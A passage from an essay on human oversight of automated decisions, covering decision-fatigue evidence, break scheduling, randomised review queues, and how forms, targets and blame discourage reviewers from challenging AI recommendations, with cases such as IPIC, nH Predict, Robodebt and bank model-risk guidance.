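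An office can find out which kind of explanation it has by showing explanations on a random half of cases whose right answers it knows. Suppose that without explanations, reviewers reject 50 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of right ones, for a *d′* of 1.28. With explanations, they reject 35 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of right ones. They agree with the AI more often and may well say the explanations help. But *d′* is 1.26, practically unchanged, so they are no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, just more willing to accept both. If they had instead rejected 55 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of right ones with explanations, *d′* would have risen to 1.77, and in that case the office should keep the explanations.

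## Scheduling shifts and breaks, given the disputed evidence on decision fatigue

After setting the caseload and the order of the screen, an office must decide how long an officer should review claims before stopping. A famous study of parole judges is weak evidence that people decide worse as they make more decisions, and the most careful recent test of that idea found no effect. Advice on scheduling often starts from the idea and cites the parole study, but people can get worse at reviewing for other reasons, which call for different schedules.

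### Four kinds of decline

Managers tend to call all of these reasons fatigue. Decision fatigue, if it exists, comes from making decisions and pushes the officer towards the default, which at the housing desk is to confirm. Vigilance decrement comes from watching for something rare. Sleepiness depends mainly on how long she has been awake and on the time of night. Boredom comes from monotony and can set in within an hour of waking from a good night's sleep.

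| | What brings it on | What to expect in a review queue | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | Many decisions in a row | More defaults | A rest from deciding |
| Vigilance decrement | Unbroken watching for rare signals | More misses | A pause or a change of task |
| Sleepiness | Hours awake, night work | Slower responses and lapses | Sleep |
| Boredom | Monotonous work | Less checking | More varied work |

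Any of the four can make the officer confirm more recommendations, so the office cannot tell from a rising agreement rate which one it is dealing with. They also worsen each other; sleep loss, for example, makes monotonous work feel more boring. In the essay *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth warns that overload and under-stimulation can affect the same person on the same day, although they call for almost opposite responses.

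### The parole boards

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings made over 50 days by eight Israeli judges who presided over parole boards. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65 percent after each break.

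Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated rulings had worn the judges down, so they increasingly took the easier course of leaving things as they were. Refusals did seem easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. When the analysis included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases was significant. This may mean that the judges were worn down by making decisions rather than by the passage of time, but cases and minutes rose together so closely that the data can barely separate their effects.

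The interpretation depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was unrelated, because cases were heard in the order in which lawyers arrived, and judges chose when to break without knowing what the next case was. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed lawyers, officials and a parole judge for *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* and concluded that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session. In their data, prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with one.

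Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the trend remained as steep.

Glöckner also offers an explanation that involves no tired judges. Suppose that a judge wants to stop at about a certain time and will not start a case that looks likely to overrun. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of the cases that would end favourably are short enough to start, compared with 46 percent of the others. Since 36 percent of all cases end favourably, the share among those she still starts is

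(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

When a judge puts off long cases until the next session, that session opens with an unusually high share of favourable rulings. Glöckner simulated a judge who made no errors but planned her time this way, and the resulting curve of favourable rulings had much the same shape and size as the real one.

Glöckner's simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take, an assumption Danziger and colleagues would dispute. The effect disappeared without that foresight, but it returned when Glöckner copied the original study's practice of dropping the last 5 percent of cases in each session and let successive rulings correlate slightly. He shows that the pattern could have arisen without tired judges, but he doesn't show that it did.

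The size of the effect is itself suspicious. A fall from 65 to 5 percent corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of 1.96, meaning that the two averages are nearly two standard deviations apart. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, argues that no plausible psychological mechanism is that strong. The largest effect in the collection of findings he consulted (*d* = 2.26) was that psychological ratings are reliable, which is close to a tautology. Commentators have nevertheless used the hungry judges study to argue for AI in the courts, and *Beware the lure of narratives*, a law journal article, concludes that the study cannot support that argument. The study also cannot support a particular schedule of shifts and breaks.

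### The theory that a mental resource runs out

Danziger and colleagues drew on ego depletion, the theory that self-control and effortful choice use up a limited mental resource that rest or food can restore. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tested the theory on 2,142 participants in a registered replication. Glöckner reports that they found a *d* of 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero. With an effect of that size, the average depleted participant would do worse than about 52 percent of the comparison group. The figure would be 50 percent with no effect and 97.5 percent with a *d* of 1.96.

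A laboratory task is much milder than a day of parole hearings or housing claims, so the replication is stronger evidence against the theory than against the existence of tiredness at work. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) describes a shift among researchers towards explanations based on motivation and attention, in which people who have worked hard become less willing to make an effort. This would matter to a scheduler, because officers who run out of a resource need rest, but a change of work might do as well if they have lost the will to check.

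### Telephone nurses at the start and end of a shift

The most careful test so far is *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025). It studied specialist nurses who answer Sweden's medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care, on five levels from "wait" to "immediately". A nurse takes about 21 calls in a six- to eight-hour shift and cannot choose the calls, which arrive in nearly random order.

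The study was a registered report. The researchers explored 203,100 earlier judgments to find fair comparisons, then wrote down their hypotheses, exclusions and analysis. The journal accepted that plan before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, so they could not pick whichever comparison showed an effect.

Their hypotheses came from an economic theory in which people weigh the value of more information against the effort of getting it. Tiredness raises that effort, like a larger *c* in the earlier inequality for checking, so a tired nurse should ask fewer questions and rely more on what she expected. The first hypothesis was that she would more often give her personal default, the rating she gives most often for that type of complaint. The second was that she would give higher ratings on average, because sending a caller on for care is safe and avoids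 further questions.

The researchers tested both hypotheses in two ways. The first test compared morning and afternoon nurses between one and five on weekday afternoons, when their shifts overlap and both groups take calls from the same pool of patients. The morning nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. The second test compared calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes during busy spells, with at least five calls in quick succession on each side of the break.

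| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of fatigue | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End or start of shift | Personal default | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| End or start of shift | Urgency | *d* = 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.102 | 22 |
| Before or after a break | Personal default | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Before or after a break | Urgency | *d* = −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 | 48 |

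A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A factor of 22 in favor of no effect means the results were 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had an effect in the predicted direction. All four factors were above 22, and the two estimates around breaks were in the opposite direction from what decision fatigue predicts.

These Bayes factors overstate the evidence for no effect at all. A Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes assumed under the rival hypothesis, and here most of the probability was placed on shifts of more than four points, although the urgency scale runs only from 0 to 4. That hypothesis would fit the data poorly even if there were a small true effect. A rough recalculation, assuming effects of about the size the researchers designed the study to detect, reduces the 22 to about 1, which supports neither hypothesis over the other,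 and the other three to between about 2 and 15.

The intervals hardly depend on that choice, and they rule out effects as large as the researchers were looking for (an odds ratio of 1.5 or a *d* of 0.2). At the top of the widest interval, a nurse who gives her default rating to 50 percent of callers when fresh would give it to only about 55 percent at the end of her shift, after six more hours of work.

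The study has limits as a guide to planning a review desk. It did not measure whether the ratings were right, so the nurses could have made more mistakes without changing their averages. They also had software that guided their questions, and they talked to people, which is probably less monotonous than reading files. Above all, they already had a 30-minute lunch, one or two 15-minute breaks and almost five minutes between calls. They held up well on that schedule, but the study does not show how they would do without it.

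### Why so many studies find an effect

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative. Of the quantitative tests for decision fatigue, 45 percent showed a significant effect. If decision fatigue did not exist and each researcher ran one clean test, only about 5 percent would show one.

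Unregistered analysis can account for much of the gap. Suppose that a researcher with a hospital's records can measure fatigue by time of day, by number of patients or by minutes since a break. She can look at prescriptions or at referrals, and can include or exclude short shifts. That gives twelve analyses. If they were independent and nothing was going on, the chance that at least one would be significant is

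1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

Real analyses overlap, which lowers the figure, but journals' preference for positive results raises it. Even an honest researcher may stop at the first analysis that makes sense, and almost any result can make sense, because researchers have counted both more and less treatment as signs of fatigue. Maier and colleagues themselves say that studies define decision fatigue inconsistently and measure it inadequately.

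Decisions can vary by time of day for reasons other than fatigue. The Swedish nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of callers around 8 a.m., 19.3 percent around 6 p.m. and 21.1 percent around midnight. Researchers using time of day as a measure of fatigue would have reported a fatigue effect. Andersson and colleagues think it more likely that different people call at different hours, partly because local clinics close.

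The same doubt applies to *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 262,456 consultations in Australia. With every 15 further patients in a day, the odds that a doctor prescribed antibiotics rose by 8.7 percent, while the odds of prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol, fell by 21.9 percent. The researchers had predicted both, reasoning that it is easier to give antibiotics than to refuse them and easier to leave preventive drugs for another day. Opioid prescribing showed no effect, and prescribing of benzodiazepine tranquillisers went in the opposite direction to the prediction. The findings for antibiotics and statins also appeared in data from a decade earlier, so they are probably not flukes. But patients with sudden infections may get the late appointments, and the analysis adjusted for patients'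 age and sex but not for what was wrong with them.

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* found that credit officers at a bank approved fewer requests around midday than early in the day. This result is harder to dismiss because an electronic system assigned the cases, so officers could not arrange them by difficulty, and the researchers checked whether the riskiness of the loans varied with the time of day. Choudhury and Saravanan, however, report small and inconsistent effects across 39,157 bail and release decisions. Decision fatigue may well exist in some jobs, but an office has no good reason to assume a large effect among its own staff.

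### Mammograms in opposite orders

Vigilance decrement has much more laboratory support, from experiments on tasks such as factory inspection and baggage screening. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) looked for it in English breast screening, where two readers check every woman's mammograms in batches of about 35. If both readers lose vigilance during a batch and read it in the same order, they are least vigilant for the same women. To avoid this, the researchers had one reader work through the batch in reverse, so that the two readers would be least vigilant for different women.

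In this trial, known as CO-OPS, software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 46 centres, 360 readers and about 1.2 million women. Readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87 percent when they were the same. They recalled women for further tests and disagreed with each other equally often in both groups. The second reader could see the first reader's decision in 30 of the centres, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it.

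An exploratory analysis followed individual readers through a batch. They were as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first, but the share of women they recalled fell from 6.4 to 4.6 percent. The NIHR, the British research body that funded the trial, concluded that readers improved during the batch and lost no vigilance up to about 40 readings.

Readers may instead have become more reluctant to recall anyone. Suppose a reader who catches 90 percent of cancers raises her signal detection criterion enough to produce that fall in recalls. On the usual assumption of two equal bell curves, she would then catch about 86 percent, a drop within the trial's margin of error. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention a similar possibility. In reviews of AI outputs, the same shift would mean that reviewers wrongly reject fewer outputs late in a batch and perhaps let a few more errors through.

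A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes to read, and in laboratory experiments the decline is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes, so short sessions do not fully explain the difference between the trial and the experiments. The trial's readers were experienced, and real patients depended on them. But the researchers did not record hours or breaks, so the trial gives no evidence about reading for three hours without a break.

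### Tired operators with automated cues

None of these studies involved AI advice, but *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The researchers kept 36 trained military personnel awake for more than 24 hours and had them search sonar images of the seabed for threats. In three of the four sessions, software marked possible targets, but it missed some real ones and marked some harmless objects.

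Detection accuracy held steady across the three sessions with cues, but as the operators grew more tired, their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. They also trusted the cues less, although the cues were as accurate as before.

The experiment cannot show that the cues protected the operators from fatigue, because the only session without cues took place while they were still alert. They may also have improved with practice, which could hide a decline, and repeated false alarms may have reduced their trust whether or not they were tired.

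The loss of accurate confidence could matter a great deal in an office that asks reviewers to send doubtful cases to a colleague. A reviewer at the end of a night shift might decide as well as she did at the start and still send the wrong cases for a second look. In the operators' real work, confidence ratings help determine what the navy sends to investigate a possible threat.

### A survey of people who oversee AI

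The Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside published a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers in the Harvard Business Review. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) presents the result as a new kind of mental fatigue, brought on by excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools. Hallsworth reports that a high degree of oversight was associated with 12 percent more mental fatigue, while workers who could hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. Some participants described a "fog" or a "buzzing" and said they had to step away from the computer.

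*AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14 percent of AI users said they had experienced this fatigue at some point. The workers most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, and were often early adopters whose employers saw them as high performers. Fortune (2026) reports that respondents said they were more productive with up to three AI tools and much less productive with four or more.

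All of these findings are self-reported. The survey did not test whether exhausted workers missed more of the AI's errors, and the reported increase in employee errors does not measure how many AI errors they caught. People who oversee a lot of AI may also have otherwise heavier jobs, or may turn to a fourth tool because they are already behind. The answers are still good evidence of how the work feels, which employers have reason to care about even if accuracy holds up. Andersson and colleagues make the same point about nurses, since their results concern how fatigue affects decisions, not how it feels.

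### A schedule that an office can defend

The best-supported rule is not to schedule people to review when they have been awake too long, because sleep loss impairs sustained attention. Reviews that are not urgent, such as those of housing claims, can wait until morning. A hospital that needs scans read at three in the morning cannot wait, but it can keep night shifts short and avoid relying on the reader's own doubt to decide which scans get a second opinion.

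The office can reasonably copy the nurses' breaks, with half an hour for lunch and one or two 15-minute breaks. Two 15-minute breaks would cut the housing officer's review time from 360 minutes a day to 330, and her claims from 24 to 22. To catch as many errors as before, she would have to raise her catch rate by about 9 percent, for example from 80 percent to 87. No study described here shows that breaks produce that increase. They are a precaution, and the better argument for them is that people should not have to work without them. If the office adds breaks but keeps the target of 24 claims, she will have to review each claim faster.

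For rapid work such as reading images or clearing alerts, a short pause after about half an hour is another easy precaution. CO-OPS found no fall in detection over batches of that length, but it cannot show what happens when readers go much longer without a pause. The pause matters less for 15-minute claims, where the officer already moves between documents and different kinds of work. Having a second reviewer go through the queue backwards isn't worth the effort.

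Rotation, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who oversee AI agents, is mainly a remedy for boredom. The officer could spend part of each day deciding claims from the documents alone, which would also keep her in practice and give the office decisions made without AI help. Hallsworth suggests protected time away from oversight and a limit on how many AI systems one person supervises at once, though he has not tested either idea on reviewers. An office with other work to do loses little by making such changes, but a reviewer who changes task every twenty minutes will lose time picking up where she left off.

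The evidence does not justify banning difficult decisions after lunch or discounting a decision because the officer made it at half past four. A manager who worries about late decisions can shuffle the queue each morning. If the office sorts claims by surname or district, any decline in decision quality during the day always affects the same tenants. Shuffling at least spreads the effect across all tenants.

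### Randomising the queue

Shuffling also lets the office test for a decline among its own reviewers. The software gives each officer the day's claims in random order and records her verdict, the time she took, which documents she opened and how long she had worked since her last break. Claims early and late in the shift will then differ only by chance, which was not true of the parole hearings.

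The officer must not be able to choose which claims to leave for tomorrow. If she postpones a long claim near the end of the day, the late claims will look quicker and simpler than those that actually came up then, as in Glöckner's simulation. When she has to postpone a claim, the office should keep it in the analysis at its original position. The office should also compare only positions she reaches nearly every day, because she reaches a 30th claim only on days when the claims are short.

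The office can study breaks by randomizing when officers take them, so that at eleven o'clock some have just had a break and others are still waiting for one. Comparing the two groups at the same hour removes any effect of the time of day. The office should write down its main comparison, outcome and exclusions before anyone looks at the data, for the reasons the twelve analyses illustrate.

The logs can help distinguish the four kinds of decline. If the officer opens fewer documents and confirms more, that suggests boredom or decision fatigue. Moving her to different work instead of giving her a rest may show which. If she opens the same documents but takes longer, she is more likely to be sleepy. A vigilance decrement would appear as a lower catch rate.

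A big office can collect the large number of claims required. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 91 percent in the first half of the shift to 93 percent in the second, it needs about 2,900 claims from each half. Forty officers who each review 24 claims a day would supply these in about six working days. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 70 percent takes about 290 wrong recommendations from each half, or 11,600 claims in all if 5 percent of recommendations are wrong. Forty officers would review that many in about twelve working days, though someone would then have to establish which recommendations were wrong. A single officer would need almost two years, and the vendor will probably have changed the software by then.

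## Protecting reviewers who disagree with the system

An officer may read a whole file, doubt the recommendation and confirm it anyway, because raising the doubt would be too much trouble or too risky. Her entry in the office's logs looks the same as that of a colleague who read the file and agreed. Few offices forbid reviewers to challenge the software, but many make a challenge slower or riskier than a confirmation, or ignore it. Shorter shifts and a better screen will not fix this, because the officer has already judged the case well but her conclusion never reaches the office.

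### What a challenge costs the reviewer

A reviewer has reason to challenge an output when

*s* × *v* > *k*

Here *s* is the reviewer's suspicion, the chance she gives that the output is wrong. The value she places on catching a wrong output is *v*, the number of minutes of her own time she would give up to catch it. The extra time it takes to challenge an output rather than confirm it is *k*.

Suppose the housing officer notices that two payslips look alike and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system is wrong to recommend refusal. She would spend half an hour to stop a wrong refusal, so a challenge is worth 0.2 × 30, or six minutes, to her. Rejecting the recommendation requires a ten-minute form, while confirming it takes one click. She therefore confirms it, and would challenge it only if she put the chance of an error above 33 percent. If the office required the same three-minute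 note for either verdict, a challenge would take no extra time and she would make it.

Offices can also lower *v*, the value of catching an error, without noticing. If the refusal takes effect while a supervisor considers the officer's objection, the tenant goes without rent support for those weeks even if the objection succeeds, so catching the error is worth less. Leaving objections unanswered also lowers *v*. An officer who has learned that only one sound objection in three changes anything will value catching an error at ten minutes instead of 30. Her 20 percent suspicion then justifies only two minutes of effort, so even a three-minute form is too long.

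A manager may set a target for how often reviewers agree with the system, because frequent overrides look like poor training. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the independent reviewer rejected about 88 and caught 40 of the 50 errors. A target of 95 percent agreement would allow her only 50 rejections. If she first gives up the rejections she is least sure of, she will catch about 33 errors instead of 40. A target for the number of claims closed has a similar effect.

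### Blame for a mistaken challenge

The inequality so far has no penalty for being wrong. If the officer disputes a good recommendation, she may have to explain herself to a supervisor who wanted the claim closed. With *f* as the cost to her of a mistaken challenge, also in minutes, she challenges when

*s* × *v* > *k* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

which means when her suspicion is above (*k* + *f*) ÷ (*v* + *f*).

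The table applies this rule to a reviewer as skilled as the independent one (a *d′* of 2.5), who sees 1,000 claims with 50 errors. She would spend 30 minutes to catch an error. To avoid a mistaken challenge, she would spend five minutes where there is little blame and an hour where there is a lot. All these figures are invented.

| Conditions | Suspicion needed | Errors caught | Right outputs rejected | Share of challenges that are justified |
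|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same note for both verdicts, little blame | 14% | 39 | 41 | 49% |
| Ten-minute form for rejections, little blame | 43% | 29 | 10 | 74% |
| Same note for both verdicts, heavy blame | 67% | 21 | 3 | 87% |
| Ten-minute form and heavy blame | 78% | 17 | 2 | 91% |

She is equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones in every row, but the office's rules cut the number of errors she catches from 39 to 17. As with the anchored reviewer earlier, her record of justified challenges looks better as she catches fewer errors.

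The calculation also assumes that she keeps reading the files. She has little reason to spend fifteen minutes finding an error that she will not report.

A reviewer's silence when she disagrees can also spoil the software's training data, much as uncorrected pre-filled labels do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training AI systems on people's responses can create a feedback loop that reinforces degraded oversight.

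### Rejections that need a reason at the Home Office

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends what officials should do next about a migrant's case. In a decision notice by the ICO, Britain's information regulator, the Home Office describes the tool as a product of "business rules" that include or exclude records based on set conditions and produce a recommendation. Campaigners call it AI, but the Home Office's description would also fit a set of fixed rules.

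Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports what the campaign group learned from a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the regulator. Training materials for officials mention recommendations about the EU Settlement Scheme, bail conditions and deportation. The official receives a recommendation based on personal data that can include health, vulnerabilities, time in detention and, for some people on bail, GPS tag location data.

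Officials have to give an explanation for rejecting the system's recommendation, but not for accepting it. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. This difference may have an innocent reason, since acceptance may set off action that is hard to undo. But a hasty acceptance is the mistake that could lead to a deportation, so extra time to reconsider would be more useful after an acceptance.

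Privacy International asks what is to stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping. The documents show that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They do not show how this difference affects officials' decisions. Measuring the effect would require the rejection rate, the time an explanation takes, and a period in which officials explained both verdicts or neither. Rejecting demonstrably takes officials extra time, but Privacy International does not claim that the Home Office disciplined anyone for it.

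### Predicted lengths of stay at naviHealth

naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group owns, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients on private Medicare plans will need care, for example in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT (2023) reported that employees had raised alarms in 2021 because people higher up were blocking their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several cases involved patients who were still so sick that they needed daily infusions for infections. "It's still happening," one employee wrote in an internal message.

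Ross and Herman, reporting for the same outlet, followed a patient named Walter. The program predicted that she would need a stay of 16.6 days, and naviHealth repeatedly mentioned the program's predictions when assessing whether she met the coverage requirements. Two days before payment was denied, a company medical director cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. Because the prediction was based on other patients, it could not establish whether Walter had recovered, and the medical director had to judge that from her condition.

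Patients and their families sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their allegation that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the program to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements. Their original 2023 complaint also alleges that managers told employees to keep stays within 1 percent of the prediction and disciplined those who deviated. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If this allegation is true, the target for agreeing with the program was stricter than any in the invented examples above.

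UnitedHealth disputes this account. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is not used to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The staff could see a prediction, assess a patient and ask for a longer stay. It is unclear whether asking hurt their pay or standing, but the evidence may exist. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the company must produce performance evaluations and pay records for its care coordinators and medical directors. It must also give the names and contact details of those involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. Anyone investigating a review desk could ask for the same records, because a bonus formula is more informative than a policy that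 encourages staff to use their judgment. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over which defences UnitedHealth may raise (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no AI. It looked for welfare recipients whose reported income did not match their tax records, often by spreading a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and live on benefits for the second half. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she truthfully reported no income, and so produce a debt she did not owe.

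Before the scheme, compliance officers typically asked recipients or their employers for payslips. Under the scheme, the department left recipients to disprove alleged debts. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

Staff could see the flaw, and Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the royal commission on the scheme that she had written to the head of her department about it in early 2017. Her objection was detailed and correct, but it changed very little, and the averaging continued until November 2019. Officers like her could complain about the method but could not stop the notices, so the department could carry on for years as if no one had objected.

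### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it may take the blame even if she had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread the state of the reactor partly because a light on their panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed.

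Elish's cases come from famous accidents, so they cannot establish how often this happens. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested a narrower question by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. If the AI had recommended standard treatment, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice. If it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. A doctor worried about lawsuits would therefore have some reason to follow the AI's advice.

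A reviewer may also expect blame for confirming errors, which should make her more willing to challenge, but wrong confirmations are discovered less often than wrong rejections. A supervisor sees every rejection, while a wrong confirmation may be discovered only if the tenant appeals. Suppose the officer, who writes the same note for both verdicts, faces an hour's worth of blame for either mistake. If every wrong confirmation were discovered, *v* would rise from 30 minutes to 90, and she would challenge at a suspicion of 40 percent. If only one in twenty were discovered, the share of denied patients that Cigna expected to appeal, *v* would rise to just 33 minutes and she would need a suspicion of 65 percent. An office that audits rejections should audit a random sample of confirmations with the same care.

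Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people need to know that they will have to explain how they reached it to a well-informed person whose views they don't know. If they know what that person wants to hear, they tend to say it. This may partly explain why attempts to make pilots and students feel accountable had such mixed results. At the housing desk, an officer who answers to the manager responsible for clearing the backlog knows which verdict that manager would like.

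Reviewers may raise few objections because the system works well or because they are afraid to object, so the number of objections is a poor measure of whether they feel safe making them. In 1996, Amy Edmondson, who studies teams, compared medication errors across eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more on record, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them.

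### Equal justification and its price

The simplest remedy is to ask reviewers for the same explanation whether they agree or disagree with the system, but this takes time. A three-minute note on each claim would cut the housing officer's capacity from 24 claims a day to 20.

The reviewer may also stop writing real notes when she agrees with the system. If she can paste "file reviewed, recommendation correct" in three seconds, while a rejection still takes three minutes of thought, disagreeing once again takes almost three minutes longer. A better form would ask which document settled the claim and what figure it contained, because answering that takes similar work whether she accepts or rejects the recommendation.

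A less time-consuming option is for the software to choose a random tenth of claims as they arrive and require a ten-minute explanation of the officer's verdict, whatever it is. She writes two or three of these a day, which takes about 24 minutes and reduces the number of claims she reviews to 22. Her verdict does not affect whether she has to write one, so *k* is zero on every claim.

Offices have a decent reason to want explanations of rejections in particular, because the next person to examine the disputed claim needs to know what the problem is. But a second officer who judges the claim blind does not need the explanation until she has reached her own verdict. If the two officers agree, the office may not need much of an explanation.

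### Protected overrides and separate roles

A protected override is a challenge to the system's output that cannot count against a reviewer who makes it in good faith. A written promise is not enough if challenging the system still makes it harder for reviewers to meet their targets. The office has to leave agreement rates out of their appraisals, credit them for the time a challenge takes, and judge a mistaken challenge by whether they had evidence for it. Reviewers should still answer for carelessness, including rejecting or confirming claims without opening them.

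A reviewer's challenge also has to stop the case. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva says companies need a named person who is responsible for the decision and can "push the red button" without penalty. This is one adviser's opinion, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. Naming a responsible person without letting them stop the case would create the crumple zone that Elish describes, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

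Stopping a case can harm the person waiting. If the officer holds up a recommendation to pay, a tenant may miss the rent because of a doubt that turns out to be mistaken. The office could pay provisionally while it looks into such claims, as it might with its backlog, and completely stop only refusals and other decisions that are hard to reverse.

Someone other than the manager with the closure target should decide disputes. If forty officers each review 24 claims a day and dispute about 9 percent, that person's team will receive about 84 claims a day. At fifteen minutes each, these take 21 hours, the work of three or four more officers. An office that cannot spare them can send on only the refusals, but some wrong payments will then stand.

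Each reviewer also needs to hear what happened to her challenge. Learning whether her suspicion was right improves her later judgments, and getting a reply keeps *v* from falling. The office can answer repeated objections together. If eleven officers report in a month that the software double-counts scanned payslips, one reply giving the repair date is more useful to them than eleven acknowledgements.

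### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have the best-known written standard for internal disagreement with a model. American regulators set out the idea of "effective challenge" in a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. Many discussions of AI governance still cite the letter, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other banking agencies, replaced it.

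The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text attached to that letter, defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need the expertise to make the challenge, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Robodebt's compliance officers lacked that standing and influence. Officers at many review desks would lack it too, because they can reject one claim after another without anyone having to repair the software.

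The earlier letter named incentives, competence and influence as conditions of effective challenge, and said well-designed pay could support it. The new definition replaces incentives with independence. The agencies still list misaligned incentives between reporting lines as a conflict of interest to manage, but they also write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and not on how the bank organises its risk management. That is a fair point, since a separate department can still be deferential and an expert who works beside the model's developers can still challenge them forcefully. But the older wording is the better guide for a benefits officer with a manager and a target, because however expert she is, using that expertise can take an hour she needs to meet the target.

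The new text gives little support for describing effective challenge as a legal duty, as people sometimes do. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, though they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover simple rule-based software. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls for them.

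The standard also concerns models rather than individual outputs. Bank experts ask whether a credit model rests on sound assumptions and performs as expected, while the housing officer asks whether one tenant's payslip appears twice. An office needs a way for objections like hers to lead to a review of the model. The agencies suggest part of this when they recommend documentation that tracks recommendations, responses and exceptions. A housing office could record every objection, who must answer it and by when, and give someone the power to suspend the software when the same objection keeps recurring.

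### When more disagreement is not more independence

An office that takes this seriously may start to reward challenges, and can easily reward them too much. Suppose the officer in the first row of the table gains the equivalent of three minutes for every rejection, whether or not it is right. She will then reject a recommendation when she sees a 6 percent chance that it is wrong, instead of 14 percent. Out of 1,000 claims, she catches 44 errors instead of 39 but rejects 91 good recommendations instead of 41, which is ten more false alarms for each additional error caught. That trade-off might be worthwhile where an error could kill someone, but at a housing desk it would mostly delay tenants' claims. Rewarding only correct challenges would be safer, although the officer could then lose by raising an honest doubt that she cannot prove.

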